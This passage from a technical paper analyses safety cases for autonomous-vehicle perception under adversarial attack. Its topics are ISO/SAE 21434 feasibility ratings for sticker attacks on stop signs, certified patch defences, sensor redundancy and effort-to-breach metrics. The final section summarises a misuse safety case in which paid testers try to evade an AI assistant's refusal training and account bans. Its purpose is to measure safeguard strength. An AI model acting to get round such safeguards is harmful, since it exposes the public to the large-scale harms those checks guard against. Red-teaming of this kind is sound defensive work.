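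The paper moves the rating from the bottom of the scale to the top, although the vehicle has not changed. If the impact is severe, the risk value in the standard's example matrix rises from 2 to 5, the maximum. Posting the file then removes another 11 points but does not change the rating, even though it may well create more capable attackers than the paper did.

The first rating is also sensitive to small changes in the time estimate. A rater who thinks the first attacker needs slightly less than a month, rather than slightly more, would score the time as 4 instead of 17, giving a total of 15 and a feasibility rating of medium.

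Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on vehicle electronics, where the same hardware can receive any of the four ratings depending on the attacker. In one attack, an electromagnetic pulse disrupts the check that a control unit makes on its software. With unlimited access to a unit, the first person to carry out the attack scores 27 (very low), while someone who follows a published procedure scores 11 (high). Someone following the procedure with a workshop's access scores 15 (medium), and someone who also has to remove and refit the unit without the owner noticing scores 21 (low).

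Smart card evaluators score the work of devising an attack separately from the work of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Breier and Hou propose rating each attack by the work needed to repeat it, unless evidence shows that every unit requires new work. They also give no credit for untested resistance. They wrote these rules for hardware, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a fleet of robotaxis with identical software.

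Under these rules, the altered sign would be rated high from the start, and publication would not change its rating. But most sticker attacks would also be rated high until the developer had test results, so the ratings would no longer help the developer decide which attack to deal with first.

### Why raters reach different results

The attack-potential method is one of three examples in the standard. Another looks only at the attack vector, and rates network attacks high, attacks from an adjacent network medium, local attacks low and physical attacks very low. The third uses the exploitability formula from CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities:

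E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where V stands for the attack vector, C for complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs and U for any action by the user. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so E is at most 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. As Breier and Hou show, both of these methods therefore rate every physical attack as very low, however weak the defences.

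Costantino and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the three methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (2025), Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who assess companies against the standard, also expect the methods to give different ratings. They warn that experts will choose different scores even when they use the same method.

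Their paper inadvertently provides an example. Its time bands run from one week to ten years, and an attack taking up to six months scores 4, compared with 17 in Breier and Hou's table. If the other factors add up to 8, a five-month attack totals 12 (high feasibility) with the paper's bands and 25 (very low feasibility) with Breier and Hou's.

A sticker on a stop sign is hard to classify by attack vector because the attacker touches the sign but not the car. A rater who classifies the attack as physical must rate its feasibility very low. Another rater could reasonably compare the camera to a short-range radio receiver, classify the attack as adjacent, and rate its feasibility medium.

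Published risk assessments of perception disagree as well. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, rated several dozen published camera attacks under the standard. They rated the feasibility of a sticker attack as low because it required specialised equipment and full knowledge of the network. They interpreted the window of opportunity as the distance between the attacker's equipment and the victim. This makes sense for a laser, but an attacker who has put up a sticker doesn't need to be there when the car arrives.

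In April 2026, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner rated the feasibility of a similar attack as medium in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They combined the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434 and applied both to five weaknesses of the neural networks in camera-based perception, such as poor robustness and poor performance on unfamiliar scenes. They justified each feasibility rating in a few words and gave no factor scores.

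| Threat | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | Needs physical proximity |
| An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | Medium | Rare input |
| Manipulated images get into the training data | High | Easy injection |
| An attacker causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium | Traceability gap |
| An implausible object causes a wrong driving decision | Low | Detectable if monitored |

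Some of these reasons have little to do with how easy the attack is. "Rare input" means rare in ordinary driving, and an attacker can stage a rare scene. A traceability gap makes an attack harder to investigate, but does not obviously make it easier to carry out. "Easy injection" would be true of a dataset that accepts images from the public, but a manufacturer that collects its own recordings could dispute it. Without factor scores, an assessor cannot tell how much closer to the car or how much more skilled a sticker attacker would have to be for the rating to change.

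Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, based on their own judgement without incident data or a wider group of experts. Such brief ratings are enough for their aim of finding the weaknesses that most need further study, but not for a safety case. With the vector method included, a sticker attack can receive any of the four ratings: very low if the rater calls it physical, low from Kühr and colleagues, medium from Pavlitska and colleagues, and high in the worked example after publication. The attacks differ in detail, but not enough to explain the whole range.

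Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that six of the seven steps in the standard's risk assessment depend on expert opinion. They propose publishing an objectivity index with each result, calculated as the average of four scores between 0 and 1 for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality. An assessor could then see which ratings come from a single group working without measurements. But the experts assign the scores themselves, and an expert who is confident but wrong would still score well on certainty.

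### Targeted attack feasibility and assurance levels

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a draft companion to the standard, would let a company state the feasibility rating it wants an attack to have once defences are in place, called the targeted attack feasibility (TAF). Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* gives the example of a customer who is building a secure gateway and asks a supplier to meet "TAF 1" for one communication path. The defences must then reduce the feasibility of a given attack to medium. The supplier can choose the defences, and the customer does not have to reveal the design of the whole system.

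Lightman, who co-chairs the project group, describes the concept as informative only, so companies would not have to use it. In December 2025, Wooderson, in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. But DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou described the document in October as still "under publication".

A carmaker could apply this kind of target to perception by asking its camera supplier to keep sticker attacks rated medium or below, which requires at least 14 points. Suppose the supplier adds a filter, and experts with specialised equipment now need up to a month to find a pattern that passes it. The attack then scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 15, which meets the target. If one of those experts posts the new pattern online, the score falls to 1 and the vehicle no longer meets the target, even though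 the supplier delivered what it promised. The contract would have to settle who pays for a better filter.

The same draft expands on cybersecurity assurance levels, which grade how rigorously engineers work. A higher level calls for a wider range of checks, more depth and more independent reviewers. The current standard describes four levels, and Lightman reports that the draft reduces them to basic, intermediate and advanced. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, suggests tying each level to the assessor's independence. The lowest level would require no assessment, the middle one an assessor from outside the responsible team, and the highest an assessor independent of the department's management, resources and release decisions.

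A high assurance level is a reason to trust the engineering process, but it does not mean that an attack is difficult. A team could meet every requirement of the advanced level and still build a network that a sticker can fool. Lightman explains that assurance levels should depend on stable factors, unlike risk, which changes over time. Publishing the sticker pattern, for example, would change the attack's feasibility rating but not the assurance level.

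The classification problem still affects assurance levels, because companies set them from the impact and the attack vector. In the current standard's example, a physical attack gets the lowest level in its impact category. A developer who classifies altered signs as a physical attack could therefore justify less rigorous work on them, even if a missed stop sign would kill someone.

### Whether an assessor could check the claim

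Whether evidence can refute a claim about a fixed level of attacker capability depends on how precisely the developer describes the attacker. If the claim is that "the vehicle resists attacks of medium feasibility or below", the developer can respond to a successful attack by arguing that it was of high feasibility. A better claim is that two computer-vision experts cannot make a printed sticker that hides a stop sign from the car in daylight, given four weeks, a production car, published information and a listed set of equipment. The developer and assessor can agree on the people and equipment beforehand, and the claim is false if the team succeeds.

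The assessor can also run this test before deployment. This is harder at higher levels, because testing against attackers who have more than six months takes more than six months, and the developer may have replaced the software by then. Testing at a lower level takes less time but supports a weaker claim.

Two assessors will probably agree on the result of the four-week test, but they may disagree about whether four weeks and two experts are enough. Testing the vehicle can't settle that, because it is a policy choice about which attackers the public should remain exposed to. A developer has an incentive to choose a level of attacker capability that its vehicle already withstands. Unless a regulator publishes a required level, as in nuclear security, assessors have no common standard for rejecting the developer's choice as too low.

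The claim also needs an expiry date, even if the level never changes. Two experts who start next year can use whatever has been published in the meantime, so they will get further in the same four weeks. The developer should state the date up to which the team could use published work, and the events that end the claim. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. Perception needs a narrower trigger because, at the rate given in the proposal for the new standard, about two and a half papers on adversarial attacks appear every day, and few of them concern any particular car. A workable trigger might be a demonstration on the same perception system, or on one that shares its main network, by people who stayed within the stated limits. This would still miss an attacker who finds a method and keeps it secret.

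## Worst-case claims from certified defences, verification and redundant sensors

An attacker who keeps a new method secret is no threat to a claim that covers every possible method. A developer can make such a claim by proving that no attack of a certain kind works, however skilled the attacker is and however long they search. A worst-case claim has the form

for every x′ in A(x), the output for x′ stays within stated limits,

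where x is an ordinary image and A(x) is the set of altered versions that the attacker may produce. For example, A(x) might contain every image that differs from x only inside one small square. The claim needs no probability of attack, because it is equally true or false whether attacks happen daily or never.

A certified defence comes with a proof of a worst-case claim. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) proposed the first such defence against patches, after finding that simple attacks broke most existing defences that clean up the image before the model processes it.

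Methods for proving such claims are either exact or conservative. An exact method determines whether any allowed change alters the network's output. A conservative method either proves that none does or gives no answer, even if the network is safe. Exact methods are a form of formal verification, and they scale poorly to large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that nobody had shown them to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the internal values that a network computes from an image). The paper's own method is conservative, but it works on networks of any size.

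### A radius within which the label cannot change

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into a smoothed one. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs the ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer. If that label has a probability of at least p<sub>A</sub> and every other label has a probability of at most p<sub>B</sub>, no change to the image smaller than

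R = (σ/2) × [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)]

can alter the answer. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the winning label cannot lose its lead.

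Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels all 300 noisy copies of an image "stop sign". By the rule of three, the other labels together have a probability of at most 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The rule of three is better justified here than in a count of test miles, because the developer generates the noise and can make sure that the draws are independent, come from the same distribution and are beyond an attacker's influence.

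But a radius of 1.16 is tiny. Cohen and colleagues explain that a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full range from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 3 percent of that range each. Ignoring colour, turning two pixels from black to white is a change of size 1.41, which already exceeds the radius. A patch covering 1 percent of a 224 × 224 image has about 500 pixels, and altering each by half the range gives a change of size 11. In this form, smoothing protects against faint changes spread across the image but is almost useless against stickers.

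The guarantee also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was provably correct on 49 percent of images under any attack within that radius, and correct on 67 percent without an attack. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12 and 44 percent. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, so certifying one would require more information about the classifier.

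### Masking a patch without knowing where it is

Masking suits stickers better because it limits the area an attacker can change, but not how much the pixels in that area change. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) applies masking to object detectors. Its software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, which makes 120 masked images. If a line misses the sticker, the whole sticker is on one side of it, so at least one masked image doesn't contain the sticker. An ordinary detector then looks for objects in all 120 images and in the original.

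This produces many boxes around the same object. The software discards a box from a masked image if more than 60 percent of the box lies inside one from the original image, and merges the remaining boxes.

To prove that no patch can hide an object, the tester checks every position where an attacker could place one. For each position, the tester looks for a masked image in which the mask covers the whole patch and the detector still finds the object. The patch's pattern can't affect that image, so one check per position covers every possible pattern.

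The attacker might still try to exploit the step that removes duplicates, by creating a false box in the original image that covers just over 60 percent of the good box and so removes it. The proof therefore counts a good box only if less than 60 percent of it lies outside the object. Any false box that covers enough of the good box to remove it must then also overlap the object, so the output still contains a box on the object.

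Xiang and colleagues tested this on VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, with two detectors, YOLOR and Swin. The table gives the share of objects that no square patch covering 1 percent of the image could hide. Without an attack, the detectors found 80 percent of the objects in VOC and 60 percent in COCO at the same settings.

| Where the patch may be | VOC, YOLOR | VOC, Swin | COCO, YOLOR | COCO, Swin |
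|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

The bottom row matters most for a stop sign, because anyone can put a sticker on the sign. The remaining objects may not be vulnerable, because the method is conservative, but they are not proven safe. The test is also lenient. It counts an object as found if the box covers any part of it, so a box around the entire image would pass.

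These percentages are averages over photographs, although each proof covers the worst possible patch. An attacker who can choose the sign, the junction and the time of day can look for an object without a proof. The car cannot check whether the sign in front of it has a proof, because the check requires the correct box and the dimensions of the patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, when images may already contain a patch.

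Some certified defences guarantee only a warning. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, where the system always gives the right label, from certified detection, where it raises an alarm whenever a patch has changed the label. An alarm is less useful to a car, which must still respond to the object ahead. False alarms are also a problem. *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier detection defence, raised them on 1.4 to 5.2 percent of unaltered photographs in Xiang and colleagues' tests. At ten frames a second, even 1.4 percent would mean a false alarm about every seven seconds on average.

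### Certified and ordinary defences in the same test

Zheng and colleagues included both of these certified detectors in their patch benchmark. They placed one, two or three patches in each image, all made with a single attack method, and measured how well the defended detectors found people. The scores below are for YOLOv3, a widely used detector.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
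|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| *DetectorGuard* (certified) | 68.5 | 68.3 | No result |
| *ObjectSeeker* (certified) | 69.2 | 68.9 | No result |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 |

With one patch, NutNet, the best uncertified defence by a small fraction of a point, scored 18 points higher in average precision than *ObjectSeeker*. But these scores come from tests against one kind of patch and do not measure what has been proved. NutNet and NAPGuard both did worse when Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against them, whereas an adaptive attacker cannot hide an object covered by a proof. The developer has to choose between a high score that a new attack might lower and a guarantee that covers only a minority of objects when the patch is on them.

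The certified methods could not handle three patches because the number of mask combinations grows so quickly. A mask for two patches combines two of the original masks, and the detector would have to run on every combination. With 120 masks, there are about 7,300 combinations for two patches and 295,000 for three. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches, each covering 0.5 percent of the image, on 200 photographs, using only 40 basic masks. The share of protected objects fell to 5.1 percent with the patches on the object. That figure is not fully proven, because an image can have more than 100 billion pairs of patch positions and they checked only one in 2,500.

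Defending against one patch is more manageable than defending against several. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, *ObjectSeeker* took 40 milliseconds per image in the one-patch case, fast enough for 25 frames a second.

### From pixels to the road

A limit of 1 percent of the image allows a larger real sticker as distance from the camera increases. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view takes widescreen images. At a distance of d metres, 1 percent of the image covers 0.0075d² square metres. A stop sign 75 centimetres across has an area of about 0.47 square metres, so beyond about 8 metres it fills less than 1 percent of the image. A patch of the permitted size could then cover the whole sign, and no defence can guarantee detection of a sign that the camera cannot see. The guarantee could therefore hold only within about 8 metres, which is too late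 for a car at 30 miles per hour, because it needs about 13 metres of hard braking to stop.

The developer could set the limit relative to the sign instead. A sticker of 30 by 30 centimetres covers about 19 percent of the sign at any distance. A safety case might make a claim about printed patches, which the developer could support with a proof that covers patches of that relative size at every distance from which the car still has time to stop. Such a proof would be harder to obtain than one for large objects in photographs, because a distant sign has few pixels and a mask that removes the sticker may leave too little of the sign to recognise.

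The proof by Xiang and colleagues allows any pixel values inside the patch, including colours that no printer can produce, so faded ink or glare on the sticker cannot invalidate it. The patch can also have any shape that fits inside a rectangle covered by the proof.

The proof assumes that nothing changes outside the patch. A projector that lights up the whole sign breaks this assumption, as does a camouflage pattern covering a whole car. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists 65 physical attacks on image recognition and classifies only 20 of them as patches. Some of the others, such as small stickers, would fit within a patch limit, but the list also includes projected light, shadows, patterned clothing and sound.

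Xiang and colleagues' proof covers only missed objects, not false detections such as a stop sign printed on a poster, though the poster may fit within the patch limit. Their software might even make false detections more likely, because it can report an object that the detector found in just one of the 121 images.

Some researchers define the set in physical terms. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certified detectors that fuse camera and lidar data, which they say nobody had done before. Their set contains every rotation of the car ahead, or every distance to it, within some range. They add noise to both sensors' data, take the median confidence that a car is present, and prove that it stays above a threshold (usually 0.8) throughout the range.

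Nobody can test infinitely many angles, so they test a grid of them and calculate how much the data could differ between grid points. Let M<sub>x</sub> and M<sub>p</sub> be the largest possible differences from the nearest grid point in the camera and lidar data, and σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>p</sub> the noise levels. The median confidence at any angle in the range is then at least as high as the lowest value, over all grid points, of the confidence at percentile

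q = Φ(−√(M<sub>x</sub>²/σ<sub>x</sub>² + M<sub>p</sub>²/σ<sub>p</sub>²)).

If each difference is half the noise level, q is about 0.24. The tester then has to show that the 24th percentile of the confidence exceeds the threshold at every grid point. A finer grid makes the differences smaller and brings q closer to 0.5, but requires more tests.

In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues certified detection of the car under rotation in 100 percent of cases, but in only 53 percent when its bounding box also had to be in the right place. The proof relies on an assumption about how the data change between grid points, which they checked by experiment. It covers only changes in a real car's orientation or distance, so it does not cover an attacker who fires a laser into the lidar.

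### From one frame to a whole manoeuvre

A proof for single frames can support a claim about the vehicle if the developer knows how many missed frames the vehicle can tolerate. In the lidar case study by Salay and colleagues, a crash required at least 14 missed frames out of 55. A proof of detection in any 42 of those frames would leave at most 13 misses and rule out that kind of crash. Unlike the original calculation, this argument does not assume that misses are independent.

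Conversely, an attack that works in many frames may still fail to cause a crash. *AdROD* includes an outdoor test in which a camera started 20 metres from a stop sign with a printed patch and moved towards it. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector until the camera was 12 metres away. Its success rate then rose to 78 percent between 12 and 8 metres and 100 percent between 8 and 4, before falling to 46 percent in the last few metres. A car that stored its early detections of the sign could still have stopped.

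Detecting an object in enough frames still does not guarantee a safe manoeuvre. In simulations by Sadeghi and colleagues, one planner crashed after a single missed detection. To rule out such a crash, the developer would also need to prove that the planner stays safe under every small position error and short detection gap that the perception proof allows. Limiting the vehicle's speed or behaviour could make that proof easier.

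### Whether redundant sensors rule out a crash

Developers can make a different worst-case claim about the whole vehicle, that no attack on a single sensor can cause a crash. This claim covers everything that sensor could output, so developers don't have to list specific attacks such as patches, lasers or sounds. Whether the claim is true depends on how the vehicle combines data from its sensors.

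If a car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker cannot cause a crash by hiding an obstacle from one sensor, but can stop the car by creating a false obstacle in one. If the car brakes only when all sensors detect an obstacle, the attacker can cause a crash by hiding an obstacle from one sensor, but cannot stop the car by creating a false obstacle in one. Braking when at least two of three sensors detect an obstacle protects against both attacks on a single sensor, provided the other two are right.

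That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each independently miss a stationary car in 5 percent of frames, and the vehicle brakes if at least two of them detect it. Without an attack, the vehicle misses the car in about 0.7 percent of frames. Hiding the car from the camera does not prevent braking by itself, but an ordinary error by either of the other sensors now does, so the vehicle misses the car in 9.75 percent of frames, about 13 times as often.

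Voting also requires sensors that can do the same job. A radar can detect a stationary car but cannot read a stop sign, so the second and third votes on the sign would have to come from other sources, such as a map.

Many fusion systems use a neural network, rather than voting, to combine sensor data, and the network may rely heavily on one sensor. In their review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, Khan and colleagues found only seven that attacked fusion systems, and several of those defeated fusion by interfering with a single sensor. These results refute the claim that an attacker must interfere with more than one sensor, but only for the systems studied. Even so, a developer cannot assume the claim is true of a car just because it has three kinds of sensor.

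Khan and colleagues found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence against a new attack without testing whether it would work. Of the 48 studies, 16 proposed defences based on several sensors, and only 15 included real-world tests of any kind. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists the fragility of fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

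The claim also leaves out attacks on several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues simulated one by adding a false pedestrian to recorded camera images and corresponding points to the lidar data. The detection software reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. They edited the recordings directly and do not claim that anyone could produce these signals on a road. They call the software a fusion model here but describe it earlier in the paper as processing only lidar data, so it is unclear how much the camera images contributed. If the software ignored the images, the experiment shows only that false lidar points can fool a lidar detector.

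A single object can mislead camera, lidar and radar together, so a limit of one compromised sensor is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, though it is convenient for a proof.

### Applying the four tests

A worst-case claim is refuted if even one permitted patch hides a supposedly protected sign, and it is undermined if the proof contains an error. The assessor can check the claim before deployment by rerunning the certification on the developer's images or on new ones. To check the redundancy claim, the assessor can replace one sensor's output with false data and see what the vehicle does. A formal proof can cover every combination of sensor reports if the fusion step is a simple vote, but if it is a large neural network, the assessor may have to rely on tests that could miss the worst case.

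Two assessors given the same set of attacks should agree about the proof, but they may disagree about whether the set is large enough. One may consider a single sticker a reasonable limit, while another points out that someone with one sticker can easily print three. Neither mathematics nor testing can determine how capable an attacker a vehicle should withstand.

The proof holds only for one version of the network and one way of processing the images, so the developer has to repeat it after each software release or change of camera. A new attack with projected light would not invalidate the proof, but it would make the vehicle less safe than the proof suggests. The safety case therefore also needs a date for reviewing the set of perturbations the proof covers.

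Evidence about the set of attacks a proof covers has to come from the road or the test track. Testers can put permitted stickers on real signs and measure whether the image changes anywhere outside the assumed area, for example through reflections or blur. They can also try attacks that the set leaves out. If one works, the developer can extend the proof, add another defence or state the exclusion, but cannot use the existing proof as evidence of protection against that attack.

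## Measuring attacker effort instead of failure probability

For attacks that no proof covers, a developer can try to measure effort to breach, which is the money, time, skill and equipment an attacker spends before an attack first succeeds. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed that effort should play the role in security that time plays in reliability. They objected that the official security ratings of the day described how carefully developers had built a system, but not how well it resisted attack in use. They wanted a figure for security equivalent to a pump's mean time to failure.

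Time itself does not work, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is.

### The effort-to-breach distribution

Let E be the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. The probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e is

R(e) = P(E > e),

and the mean effort to breach is the area under this curve, ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> R(e) de. If R(100 hours) is 0.7 for a patch attack on a robotaxi, 70 percent of comparable attackers would still have no working patch after 100 hours. The hazard rate h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, gives the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort when there has been none so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then R(e) = e<sup>−λe</sup> (an exponential distribution) and the mean effort is 1/λ.

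To convert effort into breaches per year, an analyst also needs to know how much effort attackers spend in a year. Suppose the hazard rate is constant, the mean effort to breach is 1,000 hours, and the developer fixes each weakness without making the next one harder to find. On average, there is then a new breach every two years if attackers spend a combined 500 hours a year, and five a year if they spend 5,000.

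Littlewood and colleagues modelled breaches as a function of effort but did not model effort as a function of time, partly because attackers' effort is hard to observe and differs between applications. They also thought it more natural to treat security as the system's ability to resist a given amount of effort than to average over whatever attackers happen to do. This definition suits a safety case because a developer can measure resistance in a laboratory without forecasting attackers' decisions, but these measurements do not give a frequency of breaches.

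This definition of mean effort to breach counts only the first breach through each weakness, because later ones may take very little effort. For a robotaxi fleet, the measure is therefore the mean effort needed to produce the first working attack pattern.

### Difficulties with the proposal

Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and listed many open questions. Effort combines money, elapsed time, experience and ability, and it may not build up gradually. A bribe, for example, takes an instant, and its chance of success depends on its size. Effort can also include learning on a system other than the target. An attacker who practises for a month on a copy of a robotaxi's detector has put in a month of effort that the operator has not seen.

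Attackers also want different things, and the reward they expect affects how much effort they will spend. Even failed attempts can be valuable. If a system has n possible passwords and an attacker has ruled out m of them, the attacker could sell that list, which becomes almost as valuable as a breach when m is close to n. Littlewood and colleagues left rewards out of their basic model because counting breaches is easier than valuing rewards.

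The probabilities depend on whose view they represent. The attacker knows which attacks are coming but not whether they will work. The owner may know the system well but doesn't know what the attacker will try, and may also overlook some breaches. Littlewood and colleagues suggested comparing the owner's view during a test with the view of an imaginary observer who sees every breach, then using any optimism this reveals to correct the owner's later estimates.

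The shape of the effort distribution is also uncertain. The hazard rate falls if attackers try their most promising ideas first and rises if they learn from failure, and the two effects might cancel to leave something close to an exponential distribution. Unlimited effort may not always succeed. If R(e), the probability that the system withstands effort e, levels off above zero, the mean effort to a successful attack is infinite. A valid proof against a class of patches is an extreme case, because R(e) then stays at 1 for those patches however long the attacker works.

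If the hazard rate is constant and attackers succeed independently, only their total effort matters, so 1,000 people who each try for an hour are as dangerous as one person who tries for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues considered this naive. It is especially implausible for attacks on perception, where an hour may not be long enough to set up the software.

### Students attack a real computer system

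To collect data, some of the same researchers worked with Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden on a pilot experiment, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). Final-year computer engineering students were allowed to attack a Unix system of 22 workstations and a file server while other people were using it. They had ordinary user accounts and worked alone. They had to report their working time, the resources they used and what they gained, and the system logged their commands.

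Twenty-two people came to the briefing, but only 13 submitted a report. Over seven weeks, those 13 sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. The system's owner hardly noticed the experiment. About two thirds of the methods were standard. Nine students gained full control of a workstation by restarting it in a different mode, and seven of them went on to take over the whole system.

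Olovsson and colleagues could not reduce effort to one number. In one attack, a password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations and found seven passwords. The running time can be counted as one day or as 528 machine-hours, and neither figure includes the student's own work or the work someone else did to write the program. Other attacks did nothing until another user triggered them. The researchers had chosen students with similar backgrounds, but some already knew how to attack the system and others had few ideas.

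The reports were also incomplete, because some students counted only their time at the computer and left out planning. For a safety case, this error is cautious because it makes the system look easier to breach than it is. Low motivation is a more serious problem. Many students stopped once they controlled the server, and some who had no ideas never started. If a test team gives up early, the system looks more resistant than it is, unless the analyst records that the team stopped and does not count this as a successful defence.

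Later Chalmers work did propose a distribution. Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, divided attacks into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed except by luck. In the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have to invent new methods and again rarely succeed. The times between breaches in the standard phase seemed to follow an exponential distribution, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that traditional reliability methods might apply. They repeated the exponential result in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997).

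*A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), a doctoral thesis from the same project, reports more cautiously that statistical tests showed an exponential distribution was "not improbable". Small samples are often compatible with several distributions. The result also covers only the standard phase, whereas someone attacking a robotaxi that has a new defence may have to invent a method. The Chalmers data contain few successes of that kind, so a developer cannot assume that the same distribution applies.

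### Mean effort along many routes

Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, calculated mean effort from a map of a system's weaknesses. Each point on the map is a set of privileges, such as one user's access rights, and each arrow is a way of getting from one set to another, such as guessing a password. Every arrow has a success rate λ per unit of effort. If an attacker at point k can move to several points i, the mean effort to reach the target is

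METF<sub>k</sub> = E<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> P<sub>ki</sub> × METF<sub>i</sub>,

where E<sub>k</sub> = 1/Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>ki</sub> is the mean effort to leave point k and P<sub>ki</sub> = λ<sub>ki</sub>E<sub>k</sub> is the probability of moving to i. METF stands for mean effort to security failure.

The mean effort depends on how the attacker behaves. Suppose the only route to the target has two steps that take 10 hours each on average, so the mean effort is 20 hours. A new weakness then opens a second route, with a first step of 10 hours and a second of 100. An attacker who never turns back follows whichever first step succeeds sooner, which takes 5 hours on average and leads down each route half the time. The mean effort is then 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60 hours, so adding a weakness appears to have tripled the system's security. If the attacker remembers the untried options and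 can return to them, the mean effort falls to about 18.5 hours, a more plausible result.

Ortalo and colleagues computed both versions of the measure daily for 13 months on a Unix network with about 700 users. The version for attackers who can turn back fell whenever a new weakness was the only change, as it should, but on many days there were too many routes to compute it. The other version could always be computed but sometimes rose when security got worse.

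The success rates were the main weakness. Ortalo and colleagues assigned each type of attack one of four rates, spaced a factor of ten apart, and admitted that their choices were rather arbitrary. If every rate were ten times as high, every mean effort would be a tenth as large. The results can therefore show that a change made a system weaker, but not that an attack takes 500 hours. This was enough for the researchers, who wanted to help administrators decide which vulnerabilities to fix. They did not expect to validate the figures directly, because real attacks were too rare and attacks by hired testers might not resemble them.

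In their slides *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche planned to study real attackers with honeypots, decoy computers set up to be attacked, but did not expect to obtain plausible attack rates or effort distributions from them.

*Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) reviewed 90 papers on quantified security and found little evidence that their numbers described the security of systems in operation. Researchers had often borrowed assumptions from fields such as reliability and economics without checking them against data on attacks. Attacker effort may still be measurable, but an assessor should ask for test data from the vehicle in question rather than accept a curve because it is standard in reliability engineering.

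### Testers' hours in a safety case for AI misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses attacker effort in a full safety case for an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. A hypothetical developer adds safeguards, such as training the assistant to refuse harmful requests and banning suspicious accounts, and has to argue that the remaining risk is below a threshold.

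The developer pays a team of testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests. For each tester, the developer plots a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so instead of banning testers, the developer adds to their hours the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team estimates. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

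Effort here mostly means time. Clymer and colleagues account for skill by assuming that testers are on average more competent than the attackers in the threat model, who are novices with less than $30,000. They also want testers to have at least as many resources as the novices, receive bonuses for success, and have no financial stake in the developer. If all this holds, a novice should need at least as long as a tester to succeed. The safety case does not include such a claim about experts.

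The next step converts hours into risk. If a novice makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, then

p<sub>post</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>pre</sub>(r/Q),

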